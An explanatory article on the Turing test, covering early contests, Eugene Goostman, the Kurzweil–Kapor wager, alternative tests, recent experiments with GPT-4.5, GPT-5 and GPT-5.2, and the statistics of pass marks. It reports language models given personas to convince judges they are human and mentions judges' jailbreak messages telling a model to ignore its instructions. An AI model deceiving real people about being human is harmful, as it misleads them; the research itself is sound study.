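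Judges in the early contests repeatedly mistook people for programs. In the third contest, which had five people and three programs, judges took two of the people, one discussing abortion and the other martial arts, for software. One judge rated Weintraub's winning program more human than both of them, according to Teacher Magazine's *Answers* (1994).

From 1995 the organisers allowed conversation on any subject, and by 1998 half of the judges were experts in artificial intelligence. Both changes made it harder for a program to succeed with ELIZA's tricks. Thirteen programs entered the 2011 contest, which the University of Exeter's *Loebner Prize* (2011) records in detail. The organisers asked each program simple questions, such as whether an ant is larger than an anteater, and an audience of twelve voted for the most human-like replies. Four judges then questioned each of the four programs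 with the most votes alongside a person. The judges identified the machine every time, as did four school pupils who had only ten minutes per round, but the pupils ranked the adults' winner, Rosette, last.

At the final contest, in Swansea in 2019, visitors talked to seventeen chatbots that they knew were chatbots, and there were no human witnesses, so it was no longer a Turing test. AISB (2019), the British society that organised it, announced that Steve Worswick's Mitsuku had won for the fifth time.

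### Eugene Goostman

Eugene Goostman, a program that came eighth in the audience vote and missed the 2011 final, produced the most famous result of these contests three years later. Warwick and Shah (2015), in *Can machines think?*, describe the event, which they organised at the Royal Society. Each of the 30 judges played five five-minute games, one with each of five programs, typing to the program and a person side by side. After each game, the judge marked both the person and the program as human, machine or "unsure".

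Ten of the 30 judges failed to mark Eugene as a machine, but according to the organisers' own paper at least four of those ten marked it "unsure", so at most six judges, or 20%, called it human. The organisers nevertheless announced in the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) that Eugene had convinced 33% of the judges that it was human, and they compared this figure with Turing's supposed 30% pass mark.

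The judges also knew that each pair contained one person and one machine, but at least four of those who called Eugene human also called the person paired with it human. At most two called Eugene human and the person a machine. Eugene's win rate was therefore 7% at best, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Warwick and Shah considered and rejected a looser count, which would have raised the score to 43% by also including judges who recognized Eugene as a machine but misjudged the person.

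Eugene's character helped the program pass as human. Vladimir Veselov, who led the development, said that a 13-year-old could claim to know anything, but his age made it reasonable that he didn't know everything. Being Ukrainian gave the boy a similar excuse for clumsy English. Warwick and Shah point out that Eugene did not explain who he was supposed to be in most of the ten conversations, which limits how much his stated age can account for. But some of his replies contained odd English, and at least three of the judges who called Eugene human also recorded that he was not a native speaker, so they had noticed the odd phrasing and found an innocent explanation for it.

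Eugene's persona as a cheeky boy also let the program avoid questions. When a judge asked Eugene his weight, he replied that his grandfather had taught him not to volunteer information about himself, and then asked where the judge was from. The judge, an expert on machines and robotics, decided that both witnesses were human. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson later tried plainer questions, which *Am I Human?* (Marcus, 2017) reprints. Eugene could not decide whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger, and guessed that a camel might have three legs. Most people would become suspicious of an adult who answered like this, but Eugene's persona excused such answers, as Weintraub's choice of topic had excused nonsense.

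The human witnesses made Eugene's task easier. The organisers told them to be themselves and gave them no reason to try hard, whereas Turing had given the woman in his game the job of helping the interrogator. The witnesses also wrote much less than the programs. One woman joked about how many left hands she had, and the judge marked her as a machine and gave her 20 out of 100 for human-like conversation.

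Bennie Mols, a science writer and one of the judges, wrote in Communications of the ACM about catching one program because it mentioned "my makers" and typed long replies too fast. Mols doubted that five minutes was long enough, or that a program should be allowed to play a child. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had bet $20,000 that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, but he said that Eugene had not won the bet for him, according to Business Insider's *Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet* (2014).

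### The Kurzweil–Kapor wager

Kurzweil made the bet in 2002 with Mitch Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus. The Long Now Foundation, which administers it, will give the money to a charity that the winner chooses. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules. Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text, spending two hours with each witness, for a total of 24 hours. The people must be strangers to the judges, and no human participant may have help from machine intelligence, which now includes chatbots. The witnesses may lie about their lives.

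The computer must meet two conditions. At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human. Each judge also ranks the four witnesses from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed those of at least two of the three people.

Here is an imagined result, with three invented people as the computer's rivals:

| | Computer | Ann | Ben | Carla | Verdict on the computer |
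|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | Human |
| Judge 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | Human |
| Judge 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | Machine |
| Median rank | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | |

Two judges called the computer human, so it meets the first condition. Its median rank of 2 is higher than Carla's 1 but lower than Ben's 3 and Ann's 4, so it has matched only one person and fails. If the second judge had found the computer slightly more human than Ben and swapped their ranks, the computer's median would have risen to 3, Ben's would have fallen to 2, and the computer would have passed.

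The ranking forces judges to distinguish between participants. At the 2014 event, a lenient judge could call everybody human, as several did with Eugene and its rivals. The extra time also makes evasion harder, because a program can dodge a question for five minutes by asking where the judge is from, but over two hours the judge can keep returning to the question.

With only three judges, however, the result depends heavily on luck. A computer that nobody could tell from a person would have no better chance than Ann, Ben or Carla of finishing among the top two of the four. Ties count in its favour, which raises its chance above a half, but it would still fail many trials. Presumably for this reason, the rules require at least three trials in a session, but they do not specify the outcome if the computer passes only some of them. A committee of one member from each side and a third whom both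 sides agree on would have to decide.

The bet is still open. No full session under its rules appears to have taken place, although the rules allow sessions before the final one in 2029. The controlled experiments with language models have used much shorter games. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put the chance that a computer wins the bet for Kurzweil at 85%, in answer to the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020).

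### Adding a body

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad proposed a harder version, the *total Turing test*, in which the machine must match a person's physical abilities as well as their conversation. His reason was the *symbol grounding problem*. A dictionary explains words with other words, so somebody who understood none of them could look words up forever without learning what any of them meant. Harnad argued that some words have to connect with what we see and handle. He concluded that a machine without senses could not pass even the typed test if the judges could ask anything.

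In *The Total Turing Test and the Loebner Prize* (1998), Powers drew a prediction from this. If Harnad is right, the first machine to pass the typed test should also be able to pass the total test. If he is wrong, some years will probably separate the two. So far the evidence seems to go against Harnad. Language models have fooled most judges in short typed games, while Temtsin and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that they knew of no technology able to pass the total test. Harnad's supporters can reply that a few minutes of chat is not the unrestricted test he meant. They could also say that the models get their grounding from the people who wrote the training text, but this would concede that a machine does not need senses of its own.

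Loebner's gold medal was meant to reward a version of the total test, but in 1998 its conditions were still undefined. Powers suggested a form of kindergarten "show and tell", in which the organisers would hand each witness an object to discuss with the judge. This would not penalise people for lacking a sense, because a deaf person handed a musical instrument could say that they were deaf and still talk sensibly about its purpose. Only a program that had already fooled half the judges in text could try for the gold, and none did. Nobody appears to have run the total test in full.

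After Eugene's success, Marcus and others gathered about 50 researchers in Texas in 2015 to plan replacements for the Turing test. One of them, Charles Ortiz, proposed a physical test that involved no imitation. A robot would build something from a pile of parts by following spoken, written and illustrated instructions, much as people assemble flat-pack furniture. It would also be given toy blocks and less specific requests, such as building a house and then adding a garage. It would then have to explain what it had done. This test is much easier to judge than Harnad's, because the structure either stands or falls down, but it covers only a small part of what a person can do with a body.

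### Adding a job

The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed the *employment test* in 2005. A machine would have to do the jobs that people do for pay. Its score would be the share of those jobs it could do acceptably, so the test could record gradual progress. The machine would not need to hide its strengths, because it would not have to pass for a person. This answers Hayes and Ford's objection that the imitation game rewards deception.

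Nobody appears to have run Nilsson's test across the whole range of jobs. Blind comparisons of professional work come closest, but they usually judge separate pieces of work, while a job also involves noticing what needs doing and coping when a customer changes their mind. Anyone running the full test would also have to decide whether to weight each occupation equally or by the number of people who do it, which could change the score a great deal.

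The *economic test* again hides the machine's identity from the judge. An employer takes on what seems to be a remote worker, is satisfied enough to keep them, and only then learns that the worker is a machine. The employer has money at stake and may watch for months, far longer than the wager's two hours, and a program can't use evasive jokes to make up for missed deadlines.

Running the test properly would be awkward. Employers who are told that some applicants are machines will look for them, but keeping this from employers means experimenting on people without their consent. The organisers would also need a human baseline, because employers let some good workers go and keep some bad ones. If employers kept 60% of human recruits after a trial period, a machine that they kept 60% of the time would have done as well as a person. Nobody appears to have run a controlled trial of this kind.

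Metaculus also has a forecast for a related test that involves no employer and measures only the money made. The question is whether, before 2030, an AI will carry out an instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. Forecasters put the chance at 12%, far below their 85% for the wager. They may think conversation is much easier for machines than business, but the figures are not strictly comparable, since many capable people would also fail to make $1 million.

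### What thirty judges can show

Warwick and Shah required a score of more than 30%, so Eugene would have failed if one of the ten judges who did not spot it had recognised it, because nine out of 30 is exactly 30%. Eugene had scored 29.17% at Bletchley Park in 2012, according to the blog post *Eugene Goostman has done it again!*, and the organisers counted that as falling short. Only the later result made headlines around the world, although the two hardly differed.

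Eugene was also the best of five programs, which together avoided identification in 30 of their 150 games, or 20%. If all five had been equally good, each with a 20% chance in every game, at least one would still have avoided identification in ten or more of its 30 games in about 27% of such events. Eugene was probably better than most of the others, since its results in 2012 and 2014 were similar, but one weekend's score could not establish this.

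The 1991 contest showed that a program that mostly repeated people's words could pass as human with half of a small panel, at least when the rules protected it. A contest this small cannot establish how often the program would fool other judges. Nobody ran the program without the character it played, so it is also unclear how much the character contributed to its success. In 1991, 1993 and 2014, judges mistook real people for machines, so these contests needed a human baseline too.

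## Live experiments with ordinary people as judges

Since 2023, researchers have tested language models with far more judges than any contest used. They have also borrowed methods from psychology, such as assigning judges to witnesses at random and including a weak program as a control. In the most important experiment, published in final form in May 2026, judges picked GPT-4.5 over a real person in 73% of games. In another, which followed Turing's instructions more closely, only one judge in 37 took the machine for the human.

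### Early two-party tests

The company AI21 Labs launched the online game "Human or Not?" in 2023. Jannai, Meron and colleagues (2023) report in *Human or Not?* that players guessed correctly in 68% of their chats. They recognised 73% of the people they met but only 60% of the bots, so bots passed as human about 40% of the time.

The conditions helped the bots. Players had 20 seconds to write each message of at most 100 characters, so each side sent only four or five. The game had no separate judges, since both players were guessing, and many people enjoyed posing as bots, some by reusing replies that real bots had sent them in earlier rounds. The 73% is a poor human baseline because people mistaken for bots may have been trying to look like them.

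Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, separated the roles of judge and witness and allowed five minutes per game. Nearly 2,000 volunteers, recruited through social media, played on a public website. They tested dozens of combinations of model, settings and prompt. GPT-4 passed as human from 6% to 50% of the time, depending on its prompt, though the 6% comes from only 18 games because the website gave more games to prompts that were doing well. Asking for spelling mistakes generally helped. GPT-4 passed 35% of the time with one prompt that asked for a few mistakes, and 50% with a version that asked for more. ELIZA passed 22% of the time, more often than any version of GPT-3.5.

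In their next experiment, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), Jones and Bergen paid 500 people to play one game each, as judge or witness. Judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time, ELIZA 22% and real people 67%. Jones and Bergen counted GPT-4's result as a pass because 54% was not significantly different from the 50% they would expect from guessing.

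That is a doubtful standard for a two-party test, because the judges called real people human noticeably more often than they called GPT-4 human. With equal numbers of people and GPT-4s as witnesses, judges like these would have been right 56.5% of the time, which is poor but better than the 50% expected from guessing.

### Two witnesses on one screen

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, avoided this problem by having the judge talk to the person and the machine at the same time. They ran the experiment with 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego, who earned course credit, then repeated it with 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The average age was 21 for the undergraduates and 39 for the Prolific group.

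Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge's screen showed two chat windows side by side, one for each witness. The judge wrote first in both, and messages then alternated. After at most five minutes, the judge had to say which witness was the human, how confident they were, and why. The median conversation had eight messages, so a typical verdict relied on about four replies from each witness.

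The machines were GPT-4.5, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, the older GPT-4o and ELIZA. Software delayed each machine's replies according to message length, because instant answers would have revealed that it was a machine. Over four games, each judge met one of the two controls (ELIZA or GPT-4o), one model with only brief instructions, LLaMa with a persona and GPT-4.5 with a persona. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained. Jones and Bergen published the transcripts, and in *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) language models try to judge 557 of the pairs.

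The experiment included ELIZA as a check on the judges. A win rate near 50% might mean that people cannot tell a machine from a person, but it might also mean that bored participants were clicking at random. Random clicking would have given ELIZA about 50% too, but it won only 23% of its games, so most of the judges were paying attention.

### With and without a persona

The brief prompt told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should try to convince the interrogator it was human. It also included the rules of the game, recent news and some local knowledge, such as the psychology timetable for the games with undergraduates.

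The persona prompt, reprinted in *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1* (2026), also told the model to be a 19-year-old who likes internet culture and video games, is "a bit nerdy and introverted" and doesn't try very hard to seem human. *The Transformer Paradigm* (2026), a theoretical paper that uses the experiment as an example, gives the length of the core instructions as 187 words with the persona and 21 without. Jones and Bergen chose the character after trying five prompts on seven models.

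| Machine witness | Win rate with undergraduates | Win rate with Prolific participants | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69.2% | 75.5% | 72.8% (185 of 254) |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45.4% | 64.7% | 56.3% (139 of 247) |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26.4% | 47.1% | 38.2% (47 of 123) |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 27.7% | 42.1% | 35.5% (50 of 141) |
| ELIZA | 18.3% | 27.4% | 23.3% (31 of 133) |
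| GPT-4o without persona | 16.7% | 25.4% | 21.6% (27 of 125) |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, from about 36% to 73%. Without it, neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o did significantly better than ELIZA, even though both, unlike ELIZA, can discuss almost any subject.

Jones and Bergen deny that this undermines the pass. Every program needs instructions, they argue, and a person also wrote ELIZA's script. A language model without any prompt would fail simply because it would admit to being one. This is a good defence of the claim that GPT-4.5 can pass, but part of the credit belongs to whoever thought of having it play a shy teenager. Bergen partly concedes this in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, where he says that the models can seem human but may be less able to work out how to do so.

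The undergraduates were better than the Prolific participants at telling the human from each of the six machines. They had more in common with their human witnesses, who were fellow students, and could ask about campus lunch spots or the latest slang. They also asked more questions about logic and maths. But they still picked GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human over a fellow student 69% of the time.

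A machine that was indistinguishable from people would win only half of its games, but GPT-4.5 won 73%. If the judges had reversed every verdict in those games, they would have been right 73% of the time. Something in the conversations distinguished the machine from the people, but the judges mistook it for a sign of being human.

Jones and Bergen consider the objection that such a machine has, strictly speaking, failed a test of indistinguishability. They answer that if two real people competed as witnesses, one might regularly seem more human than the other, and the machine may simply resemble that person. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old. They did not test this, but it would be a valuable control because it would show how much of the 73% is due to the character and how much to the model playing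 it.

### Fifteen minutes instead of five

To address the complaint that five minutes is too short, Jones and Bergen recruited another 205 people from Prolific and fixed every game at 15 minutes, with no early verdicts. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they gave the same persona prompt to GPT-5. The median conversation had 22 messages. GPT-5 won 89 of 150 games (59%), LLaMa won 84 of 151 (56%) and ELIZA won 16 of 95 (17%).

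Temtsin and colleagues point out that the best machine's margin over 50% had shrunk, and that nobody can tell whether the new model or the extra time was responsible. LLaMa allows a cleaner comparison because the model, persona and source of judges stayed the same. It won 65% of its five-minute games on Prolific and 56% of the longer ones. With so few games the drop could be chance, but ELIZA's win rate on Prolific also fell, from 27% to 17%, so extra time probably helps judges a little. Even after 15 minutes, though, they were slightly worse than chance at telling either language model from a person.

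### Which questions worked

Most judges in the five-minute games made conversation. In 61% of games they asked about the witness's day, job or other personal details, and in 50% they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing put in his sample exchanges. In 19%, the judge asked whether the witness was human.

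The judges who did best used unusual tactics. Some typed nonsense words or hit keys at random. Others tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model drop its instructions, such as telling it to ignore everything it had heard before. Joseph Weintraub suggested typing nonsense to expose his own program in 1991, but few judges in San Diego or on Prolific thought of it. Since nobody told judges which questions to ask, the tactic may have succeeded partly because of the sort of person who would try it.

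Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen attribute this to people having written so much about being in love or feeling the wind on their face that a model can easily produce more of it. But in their 2024 experiment, judges who asked about human experiences were right 75% of the time. The designs differ too much for an exact comparison, but a type of question that helped expose GPT-4 seems to have stopped working within two years.

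Judges most often explained their verdicts by citing a witness's writing style (27% of reasons) or how the conversation flowed (23%), and some wrote only that they could "just tell". They were most likely to be right when they cited something more specific, either that a witness kept turning questions back on them or that a witness didn't know something any AI would know.

Judges' age, experience with chatbots and self-rated knowledge of language models made no consistent difference to how well they did, which suggests that familiarity may not protect people from impostors. In Jones and Bergen's first study, judges who knew more about language models did somewhat better, and judges improved as they played more games. But those judges were volunteers who had come to the website for fun, and they may have tried harder.

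### Thirty-seven games in Canterbury

Temtsin and colleagues, at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, tried to follow Turing's 1950 instructions literally. They recruited people from their university, and each person played one game in one role. Because Turing wanted interrogators who were not experts on machines, they kept people from computer science and philosophy out of the machine games.

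The judge sat alone in a room with two laptops, each connected to a different witness, and practised on a dummy chatbot before the game, which had no time limit. When ready, the judge stuck a note reading "HUMAN" on one laptop and "COMPUTER" on the other, then moved a chess piece in front of a camera to call the experimenter, who was waiting outside. In the games between a man and a woman, the notes read "MAN" and "WOMAN".

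The machine was GPT-4-Turbo, chosen partly because it cost less than GPT-4. Its prompt told it to pose as a student at the university, use a unisex name and write formally in answers of no more than two sentences. The prompt also told it to ask few questions, make frequent grammatical errors and deny being a robot if asked.

Judges identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of its 37 games. In the other 37 games, where a man pretended to be a woman, they were right only 16 times. The man misled the judge in 57% of games and GPT-4-Turbo in 3%, so any reasonable pass mark would give the same result.

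The man's 57% is not statistically different from the 50% baseline that Jones and Bergen used without running any such games. Temtsin and colleagues still recommend running the games, which take a good deal of work, because they are what Turing described. Against a 57% baseline, GPT-5's 59% in the longer games would just pass and LLaMa's 56% would just fail, though it is risky to apply one group's baseline to another group's judges.

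The judges took 14 minutes on average to find the machine and 24 minutes to decide between the man and the woman. Only four of the 74 games ended within five minutes. Temtsin and colleagues therefore suggest that short time limits may explain why machines passed in other tests. Their data provide little evidence for or against this. The length of a game did not predict whether the judge was right, but only one machine game ended in a mistake, so there was almost no variation to explain.

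### Why the two experiments disagree

The experiments differ in at least ten ways.

| | Jones and Bergen | Temtsin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B, with GPT-5 in the longer games | GPT-4-Turbo |
| Prompt | An introverted 19-year-old who uses slang | A student who answers formally and briefly |
| Timing of replies | Software delays each message | The prompt asks the model to delay |
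| Length of game | Up to 5 minutes, or exactly 15 | No limit, 14 minutes on average |
| Setting | Online | Separate rooms at a university |
| Judges | San Diego undergraduates and Prolific participants | University of Canterbury community, without computer scientists or philosophers |
| Games per judge | Four, or two in the longer version | One, after practice |
| Human witness's task | Convince the judge | Help the judge |
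| Benchmark | 50%, with ELIZA as a control | Games in which a man imitates a woman |
| Games with a machine | 1,023 short and 396 long | 37 |

The conflicting results are most likely due to the model and the prompt. GPT-4o, a close relative of GPT-4-Turbo, won only 22% of its five-minute games without a persona, and adding a persona raised GPT-4.5's win rate by 37 percentage points. The Canterbury prompt made the model less convincing by asking for formal language, which people already associate with chatbots. Temtsin and colleagues also describe an earlier ten-game test in which judges had seven minutes and caught ChatGPT-4 nine times. A weaker model with an unhelpful prompt can lose even a short game, so the Canterbury result can be explained without the missing time limit.

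The Canterbury judges caught GPT-4-Turbo in 97% of games, while Jones and Bergen's judges caught ELIZA in only 77%. GPT-4-Turbo is unlikely to be so much less convincing than a script from the 1960s, whatever its prompt, so the Canterbury judges may have been more careful. Someone who comes to a laboratory to play one game, with a camera on the desk, has more reason to concentrate than someone playing eight rounds at home. The choice of judges does matter, since LLaMa's win rate with its persona was 19 points higher among Prolific participants than among the undergraduates.

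The timing of the replies is another possible cause. A prompt cannot make a language model delay its answer; that takes additional software, which Temtsin and colleagues do not mention. If GPT-4-Turbo's answers arrived much faster than a person could type, judges could have identified the machine by speed alone.

All of these things changed at once, so comparing the two experiments can't isolate the effect of any one of them. That would require changing one at a time, for example by giving GPT-4-Turbo the teenage persona in the Canterbury rooms, which nobody appears to have done. Temtsin and colleagues think their result might extend to other language models because, they argue, progress has become incremental. But their paper is dated August 2026, and by then OpenAI had released GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, the last of which had already taken part in a separate untimed test.

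### A test in Finnish

That test took place in May 2026. Before it began, Segersven and Henttonen (2026, *Cultural Competence in Context*) recorded their prediction that GPT-5.2 would fail. Models have much less Finnish than English to learn from, and spoken Finnish differs markedly from written Finnish, so a model trained mostly on text might sound stiff.

Thirty-six people completed the game remotely, each acting as a judge and a witness at the same time. The judge typed a question, which went to both another participant and the model, and the two answers appeared together. The judge then chose which one they thought was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. After at least three questions, they made a final choice. Games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes.

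The researchers also had GPT-5.2 write its own prompt by telling it about the experiment and asking for instructions that would make a language model a credible imitator. It proposed the persona of an ordinary Finn aged 18 to 35 who chats casually, sometimes forgets details or dodges a question, and avoids lists and balanced arguments. This partly answers Bergen's doubt about whether models can work out how to seem human.

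Seventeen judges picked the human, 16 picked the machine, and three were too unsure to count either way. The prediction was wrong, and the model passed by the researchers' standard, although 36 games are too few to rule out a modest advantage for the judges. The researchers' software helped the model by giving it the length of the human's answer and instructing it to match, so judges could not use length as a clue. The model also answered one question at a time, which is easier than keeping up a live chat.

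Segersven and Henttonen sorted the judges' 178 individual verdicts by the kind of evidence the judges had used. They scored each kind from −1 (every verdict wrong) to 1 (every verdict right), counting undecided verdicts as zero.

| Basis of the verdict | Number of verdicts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Known or supposed weaknesses of language models | 24 | 0.29 |
| Signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes | 73 | 0.14 |
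| Experience of the physical world | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |
| Wording, grammar and slang | 58 | −0.35 |

Judges who relied on wording did worse than they would have done by guessing. Their most common clue was colloquial Finnish, which they always took as a sign of a person. They used it in 23 verdicts, of which two were right, 15 were wrong and six were undecided. In one game, the judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. The machine answered in relaxed spoken Finnish, with a comma missing, that the child shouldn't worry so much about what others think. The human recommended taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge mistook the machine for the human because of the missing comma and the slang.

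In earlier games where people pretended to belong to a group, wording was the most reliable clue because outsiders eventually used the wrong words. An earlier test among rock climbers suggested that models have the opposite weakness, since the model mastered the slang but couldn't talk convincingly about fear.

### What the judges respond to

Jones and Bergen conclude that their test measures how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a person, or how badly it fits the judge's idea of a machine. ELIZA's wins are the best evidence for this. Many of the judges who chose it as the human did so because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect from an AI, rather than because it seemed intelligent.

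"Human or Not?" had already reported much the same mistake in 2023, three years before the Finnish judges made it. Its players caught bots that used vulgar language only 52% of the time, against 60% for bots in general, and they caught the bot only 55% of the time in conversations where someone remarked on spelling. The designers had told many of the bots to misspell words, so the players were relying on planted evidence.

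This weakens one of Jones and Bergen's arguments. They accept that a machine might fail for superficial reasons, but deny that it could succeed through superficial tricks alone, because in a three-party test it has to seem more human than the real person beside it. That would follow if judges looked past superficial details. But when a judge decides on a missing comma, the witness who left it out wins, even if the other knows more about being human. The persona prompt tells the model how to produce such details, and a better-written prompt gets the same model a higher score.

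A high win rate is still informative because people rely on the same surface cues in ordinary life. Someone who receives a friendly message from a stranger will look at its tone and spelling long before thinking of typing nonsense to test the sender, and may not suspect a machine at all. Jones told UC San Diego that the Turing test is "a game about lying" for the models, and that they seem to be very good at it. The experiment is a good measure of how easily a program could deceive people in a short text exchange, but its results do not necessarily carry over to other settings. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a speech version of the test, human judges classified 73% of the dialogues correctly. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 language models talked in groups where everyone was both judge and witness, and the people still mistook some of the models for humans.

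Judges can also learn. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), middle-school pupils tried to spot the AI player in a live group game. They became more likely to identify it from round to round, and they moved from casual chat to deliberately trying to exploit the AI's limitations. The judges in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games had less opportunity to learn, because nobody told them after each round whether they had been right.

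## How a pass is scored and what sample sizes allow

Researchers have announced that a machine passed the Turing test after ten of 30 judges failed to identify it (Eugene Goostman in 2014), after judges called it human in 54% of games (GPT-4 in 2024), and after 17 judges were right and 16 wrong (GPT-5.2 in 2026). The researchers did not all use the same rule for a pass, and some based their claim on very few games.

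A pass depends on how often a machine wins over many games. Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, stresses that Turing's test is statistical and quotes Shieber's reason, which is that the judge has to reject one witness even when both are people. A single lost game is therefore no evidence against a machine.

### Three pass marks

The lowest pass mark is 30%, which organisers took from Turing's forecast for the year 2000. Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 and Other LLMs in the Turing Test*, reasons that a machine in a three-party test needs to win 50% of its games to match the person beside it, so a machine that wins 30% has reached six tenths of the full mark. Giunti considers that acceptable but not optimal, and admits that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. The Feigenbaum test has a similarly low mark, one game in three. Even critics of the Turing test have misreported Turing's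 forecast. Hayes and Ford, in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, reverse it by describing the goal as a machine that succeeds 70% of the time.

Guessing would produce a score of 50%. In a three-party test, this is also the score at which the judge picks the machine and the person equally often, because the judge must choose one of them as the human. If the machine wins 40% of its games, the person wins the other 60%.

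In a two-party test, the judge gives a separate verdict on each witness, so how often judges call the machine human does not determine how often they call the person human. Giunti therefore proposes that, for a machine to pass in either design, judges must call it human at least as often as they call a person human. The threshold is 50% in a three-party test and the human baseline, the rate at which judges call people human, in a two-party test.

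The same result can pass by one mark and fail by another:

| Result | Judges called the machine human | 30% mark | 50% mark | Parity with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA, two-party, 2024 | 22% | Fails | Fails | Fails (people scored 67%) |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona, three-party | 35.5% | Passes | Fails | Fails (needs 50%) |
| GPT-4, two-party, 2023 | 49.7% | Passes | Level with chance | Fails (people scored 66%) |
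| GPT-4, two-party, 2024 | 54% | Passes | Passes | Fails (people scored 67%) |
| GPT-4.5 with a persona, three-party | 72.8% | Passes | Passes | Passes (needs 50%) |

The hardest standard is for the machine to be judged human as often as people are. Jones and Bergen questioned in 2023 whether this is fair, because the machine has to deceive the judge while the person only has to be honest. Turing's original game avoids this problem, since the man and the machine both pretend to be a woman. But if nobody tells the judge that a machine may be playing, the judge will not look for one, which makes the test easier.

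The human baseline falls as machines improve, because judges start to suspect real people too. A machine could therefore reach parity without getting any better. In the 2023 test, some human witnesses also lowered the baseline by pretending to be machines for fun. A baseline from the same judges under the same rules is still more informative than a fixed number, because whatever made those judges trusting or suspicious affected both the human and machine scores.

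The 2014 event fits none of the pass marks well. Giunti classes it as two two-party tests run side by side, because a judge could call both witnesses human. On that reading, the machine's result should be compared with how often the judges recognised the people as human, a figure that Giunti says the organisers did not report.

### When finding nothing counts as a pass

In 1976 James Moor suggested asking whether an interrogator's chance of identifying the machine is "significantly greater than 50 percent". If it isn't, the machine passes. "Significantly" is a statistical term here. Researchers calculate how often judges who were only guessing would produce a result at least as lopsided. If that is less than 5% of the time, they conclude that the judges were not guessing.

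A result that guessing could easily produce does not show that the machine is convincing. It is a *null result*, meaning that the experiment found no difference, and it can have other causes. Hayes and Ford made this objection in 1995, writing that psychology students learn early never to design an experiment to detect nothing, because a critic can always ask what would have happened if the experimenters had looked harder or differently.

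Careless judges are one possible cause of a score near 50%. Jones and Bergen point out that a witness who typed nothing would also score about 50%, because the judges would be guessing. Including ELIZA as a witness guards against this. In their 2024 experiment, they decided in advance that GPT-4 could pass only if the same kind of judges caught ELIZA. The judges did, calling ELIZA human in 22% of games, with a plausible range of 15% to 31%.

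This control helps less with the other common cause, too few games. ELIZA's failure shows that the experiment could detect a gap of 28 points, but not one of five or ten. The plausible range for GPT-4's score was 44% to 63%. The rule would also have passed GPT-3.5, which scored 50% in that experiment but had done no better than ELIZA the year before with other prompts.

The Finnish test had no weak control. Segersven and Henttonen acknowledge that their score cannot separate skilful mimicry from poor judging. They had to look at the judges' reasons to find out that many had trusted slang, a misleading clue.

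Even with careful judges and many games, a pass has two possible explanations. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) point out that judges may fail to identify the machine because its text matches human text, or because the two differ and the judges do not use the difference. In their study, a simple statistical model given features such as punctuation and typing errors told GPT-5's written answers from people's with 92.5% accuracy. People reading the same answers did better than chance but far worse than the model, so they used only part of the difference.

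### How many games are enough

GPT-4.5 won 111 of its 147 games with participants from Prolific. If the judges had been guessing, it would have won about 73.5, with a standard deviation (the usual spread around that figure) of √(147 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 6.1 games. The actual result is 37.5 games higher, more than six standard deviations, which guessing would produce less than once in a billion experiments. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true win rates that fit the result reasonably well, is 68% to 82%. The win rate is clearly above 50%, though people can dispute what it means.

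In the Finnish test, 17 of the 33 judges who reached a verdict were right, or 52%. The 95% interval for their true accuracy is about 35% to 67%, so the result is consistent with judges who spot the machine anywhere from about one time in three to two times in three. At least 23 of the 33 would have had to be right to beat chance at the 5% level, and judges with a true accuracy of 65% would manage that in only about a third of such experiments. The test is good evidence that Finnish judges do not spot GPT-5.2 nearly every time, but weak evidence that they cannot spot it at all.

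A researcher can work out beforehand how many games a test needs. Suppose the aim is to distinguish a true win rate of 60% from 50%, at the usual 5% level, with 80% *power*, meaning that the experiment would detect a real difference of that size four times out of five. The standard formula for the number of games is

n = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)]² ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)²

Distinguishing a 60% win rate from the 50% expected by chance takes about 194 games, at a two-sided 5% significance level and 80% power. The calculation is (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4))² / 0.1² ≈ 1.94 / 0.01, where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. Detecting a 55% win rate takes about 780 games, because halving the difference from 50% roughly quadruples the number needed. Detecting a 70% win rate takes about 47.

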